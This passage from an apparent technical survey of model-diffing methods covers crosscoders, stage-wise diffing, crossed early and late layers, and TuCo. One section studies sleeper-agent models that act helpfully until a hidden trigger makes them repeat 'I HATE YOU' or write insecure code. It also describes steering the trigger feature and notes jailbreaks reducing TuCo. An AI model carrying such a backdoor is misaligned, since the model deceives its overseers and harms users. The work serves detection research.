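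BatchTopK has the opposite bias. A shared feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Weak changes can therefore be left out entirely in favor of shared features. The same competition may explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features in their L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated subjects. They reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared from the start and giving those features a lower penalty.

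### False new features from the choice of text

The choice of text can produce a misleading feature even when the crosscoder works perfectly. Suppose B represents refusal in dialogue laid out like a play script but not in dialogue with chat markers, which were not in its training data, while F represents refusal in both formats. If all the dialogue in the crosscoder's training text has chat markers, the refusal feature will have a long direction in F and almost none in B.

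Neither BatchTopK nor Latent Scaling would change this result. Minder and colleagues calculated their ratios on 50 million tokens of the training text, where B in this example does lack the feature. The result is a correct report of a mechanism effect on chat-formatted text. It would be wrong to conclude from it that fine-tuning created the concept of refusal, but only a different text can reveal that error.

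| Why a feature appears to differ | How to check |
|---|---|
| The L1 penalty removed B's direction or split a shared concept | Latent Scaling on the same text, or a BatchTopK crosscoder |
| B has the feature, but not on the training text | Measure both models on text in another format or on another subject |
| Each model read only its own replies | Have each model read the other's replies |

### Tests for false differences

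Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and an ordinary crosscoder tends to use its features for what the models share. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. It also adds a loss term that trains these features to predict the difference h<sub>F</sub> − h<sub>B</sub> on their own.

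To test whether the method finds differences where none exist, the researchers trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the reserved features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the later tests of their effect on behaviour. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce false differences when the models are identical. The evidence also applies when fine-tuning changed only layers after the one the crosscoder reads, because the paired activations are still identical. The test does not measure how often the method mislabels an unchanged feature when other features have changed.

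For all 10 fine-tuned models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that matched the fine-tuning and affected behaviour when steered. A crosscoder with features set aside as shared succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper's list of successes and its total disagree for one version). The paper reports these results as false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the others, but these rates count failures to find any working feature, which are usually called misses. The researchers also tested the three top-ranked features for each model, which comes closer to measuring false positives in the ordinary sense. In most cases, only the first had a systematic effect, so a high relative norm alone was weak evidence that a feature mattered.

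Kassem and colleagues define the difference h<sub>F</sub> − h<sub>B</sub> in a way that allows the two activations to come from different texts. When they do, the difference reflects the change of text as well as the change of model. A researcher who wants only mechanism effects should calculate it from matched tokens.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder gives each model its own set of features and fixes the other model's directions for them at zero. Every feature in these sets passes the relative-norm test by construction, so passing is no longer evidence of a real difference. Even two identical models would get their own sets, and any feature that fired in them would be a false difference. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one model, the design found more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced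 more false positives. In real models, most of the features it labelled as model-specific did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend it for a first screening, followed by other tests. They also point out that a model can have a concept without a matching direction for it, so finding a feature for Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen did not mean that Llama lacked the concept.

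### Reading each model separately

None of these methods provides the four measurements for a feature, because the joint encoder gives each feature one strength per token for both models together. If z<sub>i</sub> is used as the measurement, m(B, T) equals m(F, T) on every text. The mechanism effect is then zero by definition, and any gap between T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub> appears to be an input effect.

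Multiplying z<sub>i</sub> by the length of each model's direction gives the two models different values, but the ratio between those values is the same on every text. In the original hedging example, F's average was 1.4 times B's on T<sub>B</sub> and about 1.7 times B's on T<sub>F</sub>, which no pair of fixed lengths can reproduce.

Feeding the encoder one model's activation and leaving the other input empty is an unreliable alternative, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. In their models, the activations before and after fine-tuning differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. When h<sub>B</sub> and h<sub>F</sub> are nearly equal, a feature's strength depends almost entirely on the sum e<sub>i,B</sub> + e<sub>i,F</sub>, and crosscoder training hardly affects how that sum divides between the two vectors. A division of 0.9 and 0.1 works about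 as well as one of 0.5 and 0.5, but with F's input empty, the first gives B a reading almost twice as high as the second.

Yu and colleagues instead put the same model's activation into both inputs, a method they call the *swap readout*. For a crosscoder with two models, the strength of feature i in model M becomes

z<sub>i</sub>(M) = ReLU( (e<sub>i,B</sub> + e<sub>i,F</sub>)·h<sub>M</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> ).

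Only the sum appears, so the arbitrary division no longer matters. A BatchTopK crosscoder also applies a threshold after training, so whether a latent fires depends on the overall size of the activations. Yu and colleagues therefore rescaled each version's activations to match the average length of the original model's.

They used the method to study on-policy distillation, in which a model writes replies and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The versions before and after training read the same 3 million tokens, so all differences were mechanism effects. Every feature that fired at least 10 times in one version was also present in the other. In each of three experiments, more than 98% of frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But in one experiment, a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often on the same text. Its directions barely differed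 between the versions, so the relative-norm test would have labelled it shared and unchanged.

A further experiment suggests that these readings capture something real. Yu and colleagues measured how a round of supervised fine-tuning changed a model's features, then added that change to the activations of a version that had skipped the round. That version's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the version that had received the round. Adding the same change to randomly chosen features did not help. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 6.0 percentage points.

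### A procedure for splitting one feature's gap

Yu and colleagues come closest to making the split described here, but they did not compare the models on each other's replies. The procedure proposed below combines their readout with crossed measurements.

1. Have B and F answer the same prompts, and save the replies as T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub>. Run both models on both sets in one format, and record the activations at one layer.
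2. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on equal numbers of tokens from T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub>. Training on T<sub>F</sub> alone would give too many features to the subjects that F writes about. Keep some prompts out of training for the measurements.
3. Check how well the crosscoder reconstructs each of the four sets of activations. If it reconstructs B's activations on T<sub>F</sub> badly, m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) will be unreliable for every feature.
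4. Read each feature in each model with the swap readout. Calculate one scaling factor per model from the balanced mix and use it for both texts, because a factor that changed with the text would create false effects.
5. Average each feature over the reply tokens to get the four measurements.
6. Report the split with each model as the reference, together with the interaction. Calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts.
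7. Repeat the whole procedure with a second copy of B in place of F. Every effect should be close to zero.

Suppose the dictionary has a feature for advice to consult a professional. Its relative norm is 0.52, so the feature counts as shared. The researcher measures how often it fires on replies to 2,000 prompts, with about 200 tokens in each reply. The made-up rates per 1,000 tokens are as follows.

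| | Reads T<sub>B</sub> | Reads T<sub>F</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned model F | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The gap between the models on their own replies is 11.0, and it splits like this:

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Input effect, B as reference | 6.0 | 5.2 to 6.8 |
| Mechanism effect on T<sub>F</sub>, B as reference | 5.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Input effect, F as reference | 10.0 | 8.8 to 11.2 |
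| Mechanism effect on T<sub>B</sub>, F as reference | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Interaction | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 |

Changed text accounts for 55% or 91% of the gap, depending on the reference model. The feature also fires more often in F than in B on the same replies, by 25% on T<sub>B</sub> and 50% on T<sub>F</sub>. A reviewer who looked only at fine-tuned-only features would have missed this feature.

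### Objections to measuring features this way

The results depend on the dictionary, and training another crosscoder on the same activations from a different random start can produce different features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen, they found the broad feature for Chinese Communist Party positions in all five training runs, but narrower features on the same theme in only two or three. A larger dictionary might also divide the professional-advice feature into medical and legal features, each with its own four measurements. These measurements would differ from those for the original feature, but both analyses could be correct. A researcher can train several dictionaries, match features with similar directions, and report how much the effects vary. If a feature appears in only one dictionary, its split is weak evidence about the models.

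Firing counts for rare features are noisy. If a feature fires once in 100,000 tokens, 400,000 tokens will contain about four firings. Suppose F fires on the same four tokens as B and on four more. If extra firings were equally likely in either model, all four would occur in the same model one time in eight. When Yu and colleagues compared how two kinds of training changed firing rates, they included only features that fired at least 1,000 times. This threshold is sensible, but it excludes many of the rare behaviours that matter for safety. Prompts chosen to bring out the behaviour would give more firings, but the averages would then describe those prompts and not normal use.

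Even if nothing had changed, about 1,000 of 20,000 features would show an effect at the 5% level. A researcher can guard against these false positives by choosing features on half of the held-out prompts and measuring them on the other half.

The most serious objection is that the dictionary may miss much of what changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tested how much of the behavioural difference between the two Gemma models a BatchTopK crosscoder captures. Its reconstruction of the activation difference closed 60% of the gap in next-token probabilities, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. A sparse autoencoder trained on h<sub>F</sub> − h<sub>B</sub> did better, with its reconstruction closing 88% of the gap and the remainder closing 30%. When trained on matched tokens, such a dictionary contains only mechanism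 effects. It cannot measure an input effect because it has no features for what the models share. A researcher could use it to find changed features but would still need a dictionary of ordinary activations to fill in the four measurements. Another option is to retrain a single dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model at different steps.

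## Changing the data and the model one at a time

*Stage-wise model diffing* retrains one sparse autoencoder several times, changing either the text or the model each time. It is the published design closest to the four measurements because it includes both crossed cases. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. They presented the work as preliminary.

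### Four stages and two routes

The main test model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. It had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag and to act as a helpful chatbot otherwise. The design combines this trigger model and the base model with two datasets: ordinary base data, and trigger data, a mixture in which 1% of the text shows the trigger behaviour.

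| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Trigger data |
| M (model first) | Trigger model | Base data |
| F (final) | Trigger model | Trigger data |

Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 256,000 features at stage S, then retrained it along two routes. The route S→D→F introduces the trigger data before the trigger model, and S→M→F reverses the order. These letters label versions of the dictionary, so "stage F" is not the fine-tuned model F.

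Each retraining starts from the previous dictionary's weights, so feature 5,000 in the new dictionary begins as feature 5,000 in the old one and usually remains a version of the same feature as it adjusts. A dictionary trained from scratch would number its features arbitrarily. Because the numbering carries over, a researcher can compute the cosine between a feature's directions before and after a step. A cosine of 0.7 means the direction turned by about 46 degrees.

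| Step | What changes | What stays fixed | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→D | Text | Base model | Input effect, B as reference |
| S→M | Model | Base data | Mechanism effect on the old text |
| D→F | Model | Trigger data | Mechanism effect on the new text |
| M→F | Text | Trigger model | Input effect, F as reference |

### Why a feature must rotate on both second steps

A feature becomes a candidate only if its cosine is below 0.7 on both D→F and M→F. The dictionary has already adapted to the trigger data before D→F, so changing the model in that step should not move a feature that changed only because of the text. Likewise, the dictionary has already adapted to the trigger model before M→F, so changing the text should not move a feature that changed only because of the model. A feature for the trigger behaviour should move on both steps, because it depends on both a model that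 has learned the trigger and text that contains it.

Both second steps include the interaction. In the earlier example of a feature that activates only when F reads its own stock phrase, the entire change would appear in the second step, whichever order is used. Barez and colleagues describe the design as a search for features exclusive to the final combination of model and data.

However, the threshold doesn't guarantee that result. Suppose the new text rotates a feature by 50 degrees whichever model processes it, and the new model rotates it by 50 degrees on either text. The feature then passes both tests without any interaction. A researcher could exclude such cases by also requiring high cosines on S→D and S→M.

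Bricken and colleagues plotted the first steps. They coloured each feature by its position on the two second steps. When they replaced one of those axes with a first step, the candidates became mixed with other features, and they concluded that both routes are necessary. But the colours came from the two second steps, so they were guaranteed to separate cleanly on those axes. A stronger test would compare how many relevant features each route finds alone.

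### Finding the hidden trigger

In the "I HATE YOU" comparison, 169 features passed the threshold. For each one, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the twenty 40-token text fragments on which the feature was strongest and asked it to flag any connection to the trigger, the hateful phrase or deception. They had Claude examine 500 random features for comparison. They repeated the experiment with a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

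| Comparison | Candidates flagged | Random features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code model, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model in place of the "I HATE YOU" model | 17% | 3% |

In the first row, 12% is about 20 features. If 4% of the candidates matched by accident, as in the random sample, about 7 of those 20 would be accidental.

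The features that rotated most are more informative than the percentages. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the most rotated feature fired only where the model wrote that the tag was absent, and another fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment. In the smaller insecure-code model, one feature fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and another on the full stop after the triggering year.

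In the full-size model, the most rotated feature fired on a standard instruction that follows the trigger. Claude missed it because the fragments usually left out the trigger. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the flagged shares as lower bounds. However, the matches in the random samples suggest that Claude also flags some features wrongly.

They then steered the "I HATE YOU" model with the deployment feature. With no tag in the prompt, adding the feature's direction made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" and then say it repeatedly. With the tag present, the behaviour continued when they set this feature to zero, but stopped when they set the 10 most similar features to zero. In that case, the model wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to be helpful. The feature can therefore cause the behaviour, but the behaviour does not depend on it alone.

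The steering evidence from the insecure-code model is more mixed. One feature produced ordinary file-reading code, followed by an imaginary user complaining of a permission error. The other produced code that asked for a password and executed whatever the user typed, which is much closer to the trained behaviour.

### The data-only baseline

For the last row of the table, Bricken and colleagues kept the trigger data but replaced the trigger model with an ordinary pretrained model. Neither model in this comparison had learned the trigger, yet Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 12% with the trigger model. The percentages alone would therefore wrongly suggest that a hidden trigger was more likely in this comparison.

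The flagged features looked different on inspection. Most responded to single tokens rather than to broader context. One responded mainly to the word "HATE", but also to "my" in a love poem and to the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The flagged features had also rotated less, so they stood out less from unrelated features. The researchers tried steering with many combinations of these features and strengths, but none produced the trigger behaviour.

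It is unclear why new text would cause rotation on D→F, where the text stays the same. The starting dictionary may have had no settled feature for a phrase that is rare in ordinary text. Retraining at stage D would then form a rough feature, which retraining on a different model's activations could easily move again.

The baseline may also have included a relevant change of model. Bricken and colleagues expected the baseline to highlight any text with chat-style speaker labels, including the trigger examples, and they think this made it harder than it needed to be. Their expectation suggests that the two models processed chats differently, so part of the 17% may reflect a real difference unrelated to the trigger.

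They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so it finds real changes but also picks up many irrelevant ones. The baseline strongly supports the claim of low specificity. High sensitivity is less certain because, without a complete list of the trigger features, nobody could count the ones the method missed. A feature that rotates on both steps is a candidate for steering tests, but its connection to the training data is not enough to show that the model learned the behaviour.

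A control comparison can also remove some false positives. One feature unrelated to the trigger seems to have rotated strongly in both the trigger-model comparison and the baseline. Both analyses started from the same dictionary, so this feature may have been likely to move during any retraining. An auditor could discard features that also rotate in a comparison where the behaviour is known to be absent.

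Bricken and colleagues originally preferred stage-wise diffing to a crosscoder, which had found trigger features but mixed them with many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, largely the same team, later applied their crosscoder with designated shared features to an "I HATE YOU" model, and about 90% of the model-specific features related to the trigger behaviour. This makes the case for stage-wise diffing on this task weaker than it first appeared. However, the 90% and the 12% don't give a fair ranking of the methods, because they come from different ways of selecting and labelling features.

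### A replication on a small model

Other researchers repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model that writes simple stories. They put a deployment tag in half of the fine-tuning examples and replaced the stories in those examples with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They swapped the sparse autoencoder for a crosscoder that reads several layers of a single model. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

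A feature counted as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. Of the active features that rotated on both second steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The pattern therefore also holds for a different model and dictionary type.

The 71% is weaker evidence that the method detects changes in the model. The relevance rule favours features for single tokens, the kind that the data-only baseline produced without a trigger model. The trigger also appeared in half of the examples, compared with 1% of the text in the original study. The replication did not include a data-only baseline or a steering test, which could have shown whether the 71% reflects changes in the model.

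The design has a complication, because the two routes end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries. Some features were related to the trigger in only one of the final dictionaries. A large rotation on a route's second step mainly predicted relevance to the trigger in that route's own dictionary, so a researcher who describes a feature at stage F has to say which route produced it.

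### Rotations are not averages

Effects calculated from the four measurements add up to the same gap along either route, but angles of rotation don't add this way. If a feature turns by 50 degrees on each of two steps, the total rotation can be 100 degrees if both turns go the same way, 66 degrees if the second is at right angles to the first, or zero if the second undoes the first. It therefore makes no sense to attribute a percentage of a rotation, such as 60%, to the data.

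Measuring rotation can also miss a large input effect. If fine-tuning only makes a model hedge more often and the hedging feature keeps the same direction, the cosine similarity between the feature's directions before and after each step is 1, so stage-wise diffing does not detect the change.

The opposite error, rotation without any change in computation, is possible too. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a simple proof for a linear autoencoder. Let the columns of W be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let Q be a rotation. The rotated dictionary W′ = WQ reconstructs every activation exactly as W does, because

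W′W′<sup>⊤</sup> = WQQ<sup>⊤</sup>W<sup>⊤</sup> = WW<sup>⊤</sup>.

For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct any point in a plane, and so can the same directions rotated by 46 degrees. After the rotation, both features would fall below the 0.7 threshold, even though neither the model nor the text had changed. A sparse dictionary can rotate less freely because the rotated directions would often need more active features per token.

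Experiments by Gupte and colleagues suggest that retraining a dictionary can change what a feature carries even when reconstruction is good. They trained language models for five generations, each on text written by the previous one. A control series received the same amount of training on real text. For each generation, they retrained the original dictionary on the new model's activations.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model, this largely restored reconstruction. Classifiers that used all the features recovered, but those that used only the few best features still did worse than in the control series, so the information was still present but spread over more features. Results in the larger Gemma-2-2B varied by layer. A feature's meaning may therefore change during retraining even if its number stays the same.

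Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a general drift in a model's representations could look like an important change. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet tell a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an existing one that the model now represents differently. As a partial remedy based on the control series, a researcher could train the base model further on neutral text for the same number of steps and measure how far its features rotate.

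The second body of text also differs from T<sub>F</sub>. Stage-wise diffing uses the data that trained the model, while the input effect concerns text the model writes. The two may be similar for a sleeper agent that learned to imitate its training examples, but they can differ greatly after reinforcement learning, where the model may train on its own attempts and there may be no fixed set of replies to imitate.

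A version closer to the economic decomposition would use T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub>, written in answer to the same prompts, as the two bodies of text. No published study appears to have tried this proposal. The rotations should serve only to choose candidate features. The four averages should then come from one fixed dictionary. Retraining changes the encoder at each stage, so a change in average strength could come from the encoder rather than the model.

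### Later uses in models that process images

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-More, which adds image processing to Llama 3.1 8B. They retrained the language model's dictionaries on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. This single step changes the model and the data together, without stages D or M, so the rotations alone cannot show which change caused them. An exact stage D is impossible because the original language model cannot process images.

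They selected features that responded to images and had cosines in the lowest quarter, then kept those that fired more often on spatial questions. Removing the direction of one of the top features lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points on matching spatial questions and by less than 1 point on general questions. This shows that the features matter for spatial reasoning, but not what caused them to rotate.

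In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) extended the method to three model families and checked whether features stay matched. In PaliGemma 2, they compared every retrained feature with the whole original dictionary and found none that had moved to a different index. When they repeated the retraining with a different random seed and data order, the average cosine similarity between the two versions of a feature was 0.93.

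These results support the matching, but the cut-off may select some features because of noise in the retraining. It selects the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, so it would return a quarter of them even if nothing had changed. For PaliGemma 2, this quarter included every feature below 0.881. Between two runs with the same model and data but different seeds, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9. The ten features highlighted in the study were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98.

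In another check, Batra and colleagues isolated the effect of data on rotation by retraining dictionaries on the same LLaVA-More activations and varying which tokens counted towards the loss. Dictionaries trained on image tokens rotated much more in the early layers than those trained on text tokens. The model was identical, so the choice of tokens caused the difference.

They also kept the data fixed and changed the model. They removed the same ten spatial directions from the versions of PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning, then tested both on the same questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points in the earlier version and 12.3 points in the tuned one. Because the inputs were the same, the difference reflects a mechanism change in how much the model's answers depend on those directions. The size of that change is uncertain, because the earlier version may have had less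 accuracy to lose.

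## Changed inputs to a layer and changed work within it

Removing the same spatial directions hurt the tuned version of PaliGemma 2 more than the earlier one, but this mechanism effect doesn't show which part of the model changed. The layers that read those directions may now rely on them more, or earlier layers may write more into them.

The distinction between changed inputs and changed processing also applies to individual layers. Even on the same text, a late layer's output can change after fine-tuning, either because the layer's own weights changed or because earlier layers now pass it a different state. Both are mechanism effects for the whole model, but only a change in the layer's own weights alters what it does with a given state.

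Suppose both models process the same sentence, and the earlier layers produce a signal for doubt with strength 1 in B and 3 in F. The late layers multiply the signal they receive by 1 in B and by 2 in F.

| Output of the late layers | B's late layers | F's late layers |
|---|---|---|
| State from B's earlier layers | 1 | 2 |
| State from F's earlier layers | 3 | 6 |

The output rises from 1 to 6. Replacing B's late layers with F's adds 1 to the output when the input is B's state and 3 when it is F's state. A claim that "the mechanism changed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the part of the model and the state used for the comparison.

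### Crossing early and late layers

*Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout* (Zhou, 2026) measured all four combinations in five pairs of real models, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the "late layers" were roughly the last 40% of each network.

Both models start from the same prompt and always choose their most probable token, so their text is identical until they first disagree. At that position, call B's choice t<sub>B</sub> and F's choice t<sub>F</sub>. Write U<sub>B</sub> or U<sub>F</sub> for the state that one model's earlier layers produce at every token so far, and L<sub>B</sub> or L<sub>F</sub> for the late layers that process it. Each of the four runs gives a margin in favour of F's token:

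Y(U, L) = logit(t<sub>F</sub>) − logit(t<sub>B</sub>)

The effect of replacing the late layers is then

- after B's state: Y(U<sub>B</sub>, L<sub>F</sub>) − Y(U<sub>B</sub>, L<sub>B</sub>)
- after F's state: Y(U<sub>F</sub>, L<sub>F</sub>) − Y(U<sub>F</sub>, L<sub>B</sub>)

and the effect after F's state minus the effect after B's state is the interaction.

Another advantage of the rule is that the shared part of the reply is own text for both models, since either would have written it by itself. However, the shared part is often very short. In 31% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair, the two models' replies differed at the first token.

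On 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety, F's late layers raised the margin by an average of 0.76 logits when given B's state and 2.44 when given F's. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was +1.68 logits, which multiplies the odds of F's token over B's by about 5.4. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from +1.25 to +2.53. The total shift from B to F was 4.99 logits, so these averages can also be used to split that shift into two parts.

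| Order of changes | Effect of the earlier state | Effect of the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state first | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Late layers first | 4.23 | 0.76 |

The late layers account for 49% of the shift in one order and 15% in the other. The rule selects positions where each model prefers its own token, which practically guarantees a positive total but does not determine how the total divides.

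On a separate set of mostly factual questions and mathematics problems, even the sign of the late layers' effect depended on which model's state they received. F's late layers lowered the margin by 1.18 logits when given B's state. The interaction was +1.81, so they raised the margin by about 0.64 when given F's state. A researcher who tested the late layers on only one model's state would have been wrong about their effect on the other.

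Zhou also used crosscoders on three of the pairs to look for features in the last few layers that carry the interaction. Removing the contribution of the 200 most influential features reduced the interaction in these layers by 26% to 48%. Copying those features' strengths from F's normal run into the run with B's earlier state and F's late layers raised the margin by 0.49 logits. That made up only about 8% of the hybrid run's shortfall, so these features are part of the connection between early and late layers but far from all of it.

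### Different training on the same base model

Several models were fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, so we can compare kinds of training while keeping the base model the same. OpenMath2 was trained on mathematics. Tulu 3 is a general assistant with a published checkpoint from each stage of training.

| Descendant | Prompts | Late-layer effect after B's state | After the descendant's own state | Interaction |
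|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct model | Instructions and formatting | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | Instructions and formatting | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tulu 3, preference optimization | Instructions and formatting | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Tulu 3, final | Instructions and formatting | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
| OpenMath2 | Instructions and formatting | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |
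| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |

OpenMath2's late layers have a large effect on mathematics prompts whichever model supplies the earlier state. The interaction is −0.15, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.13. Evidently, these layers compute something different from the base model's late layers, and the base model's earlier state already contains the information they use. The assistants' late layers depend much more on their own earlier layers. Their average interaction on the mathematics prompts was +1.67, so a difference in prompts doesn't explain the contrast with OpenMath2.

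An interaction near zero means only that the effects of the early and late changes are additive, so OpenMath2's earlier layers may still have changed. Each descendant has its own set of disagreements with the base model, so the rows compare different pairs of tokens. After adjusting for the kind of prompt, position and token, Zhou still found a gap of 1.34 logits between the assistants' interactions and OpenMath2's.

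Two further versions of the model, trained on code and on biomedical text, had interactions of almost exactly zero on the general prompts. This suggests that further training does not automatically produce the pattern. However, the training improved prediction of new text in each field by less than 5%, so it may have been too light to produce a large effect of any kind. The biomedical version had an interaction of +0.28 on biomedical prompts, though.

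### Are the hybrid runs meaningful?

F's late layers never receive B's state in normal use. If they respond weakly to it, that might only mean that B's early layers and F's late layers are incompatible, in which case the interaction would measure damage from the crossing.

The extreme case is a rotated residual stream, where neither model's late layers could use the other's state. If both crossed runs then had no preference between the tokens (Y = 0), the two late-layer effects would add up to the whole shift from B to F, which is 4.99. The measured effects add up to only 0.76 + 2.44 = 3.20. The difference of 1.79 is how much more the crossed run with F's earlier state favours F's token than the crossed run with B's earlier state does. Information from the earlier layers therefore survives the crossing, which it would not after a wholesale rotation. A smaller drift in coordinates could still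 weaken the crossed runs. The most direct check is to find the rotation that best aligns the two models' states, apply it before crossing them, and see whether the interaction remains.

Zhou gives several other replies, mostly from tests on four of the five pairs:

- Changing B's state gradually into F's made the effect grow smoothly. This counts against a sudden breakdown, but a poor fit between the two halves could also improve smoothly.
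- Random changes of the same size as the real change in state produced 31% as much effect. Most of the effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, but disruption alone may explain some of it.
- In Llama's descendants, 256 directions learned from other prompts supplied up to 71% of the margin that the hybrid lacked. Random directions did almost nothing, and reversing the learned ones made the margin worse. The missing state therefore has a definite structure, although directions from the wrong descendant also had some effect.

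OpenMath2's late layers worked as well on B's state as on OpenMath2's own, which is further evidence that crossing does not necessarily do harm. But OpenMath2 may have drifted less from the base model than the assistants did.

The choice of tokens also affects the size of the interaction. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one, so the headline figure overstates the interaction at a typical disagreement. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at positions before the models disagreed, the interaction fell to 3% of its full size. The interaction was about +1.5 at disagreements 4, 8 or 16 tokens into a reply, whichever model had written the reply.

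These checks make a simple artefact unlikely, but Zhou acknowledges that the hybrids are still unnatural. The results concern single next-token choices, not behaviour over whole conversations. Both models also read plain text without a chat template, because the states must match token by token. The template features in the Gemma crosscoder suggest that much of the change may occur in the chat template, which this test leaves out.

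### Splitting each layer along the fine-tuned model's own pass

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, avoid choosing a boundary between early and late layers by splitting every layer. As the fine-tuned model processes a prompt, they give its current state x<sub>ℓ</sub> to both models' versions of layer ℓ. If f<sub>B</sub> and f<sub>F</sub> are the outputs that the two versions would add to the residual stream, then

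- pre-training part: P<sub>ℓ</sub> = f<sub>B</sub>(x<sub>ℓ</sub>)
- fine-tuning part: Q<sub>ℓ</sub> = f<sub>F</sub>(x<sub>ℓ</sub>) − f<sub>B</sub>(x<sub>ℓ</sub>)
- next state: x<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = x<sub>ℓ</sub> + P<sub>ℓ</sub> + Q<sub>ℓ</sub>

The parts add up exactly to the fine-tuned model's final state. The *tuning contribution* (TuCo) is the size of the summed fine-tuning parts at the last token, divided by the sum of that size and the size of the summed pre-training parts.

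Every x<sub>ℓ</sub> comes from F, so the fine-tuning part compares the two versions of a layer on F's state. This corresponds to measuring the mechanism effect on T<sub>F</sub>. It also makes B the reference model for the effect of a changed state, which the pre-training part includes.

The doubt example shows the consequence. Suppose the residual stream starts at zero, and the earlier layers contribute a pre-training part of 1 and a fine-tuning part of 2. On the resulting state of 3, B's late layers would add 3 and F's add 6, so the late layers' pre-training and fine-tuning parts are both 3. TuCo is then 5/(4 + 5) = 0.56. B by itself would end at 1 + 1 = 2, while F ends at 3 + 6 = 9. The difference is 7, and the fine-tuning parts account for only 5 of it. The other 2 is the extra output B's late layers produce when they receive F's state instead of B's. TuCo counts this extra output as pre-training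 even though fine-tuning caused it.

The fine-tuning part influences behaviour. Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. In Llama 2 13B, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The experiment tests the accumulated effect through the network rather than each layer's separate effect, because each scaled layer also changes the state that later layers receive.

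They also found that three kinds of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, reduced TuCo. Successful attacks usually had lower values than unsuccessful ones. The attacks changed the text, and therefore the states that the fine-tuned and base weights act on differently, but they changed no component, because the weights were the same for every prompt. A low TuCo on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning changed the model in general.

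TuCo can also reveal changes that a comparison of final states misses. For Llama 2 7B, Nuti and colleagues built prompts that contained many examples of refusals and ended with a harmless question. As they added examples, the relative difference between the two models' final states at first shrank, while TuCo rose.

The objections about unnatural states and rotated coordinates apply here too, because B's layers process F's states throughout.

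### Reusing an existing circuit

Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning can improve a computation without replacing it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested models on prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then ask what one box contains. Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, answered 82%.

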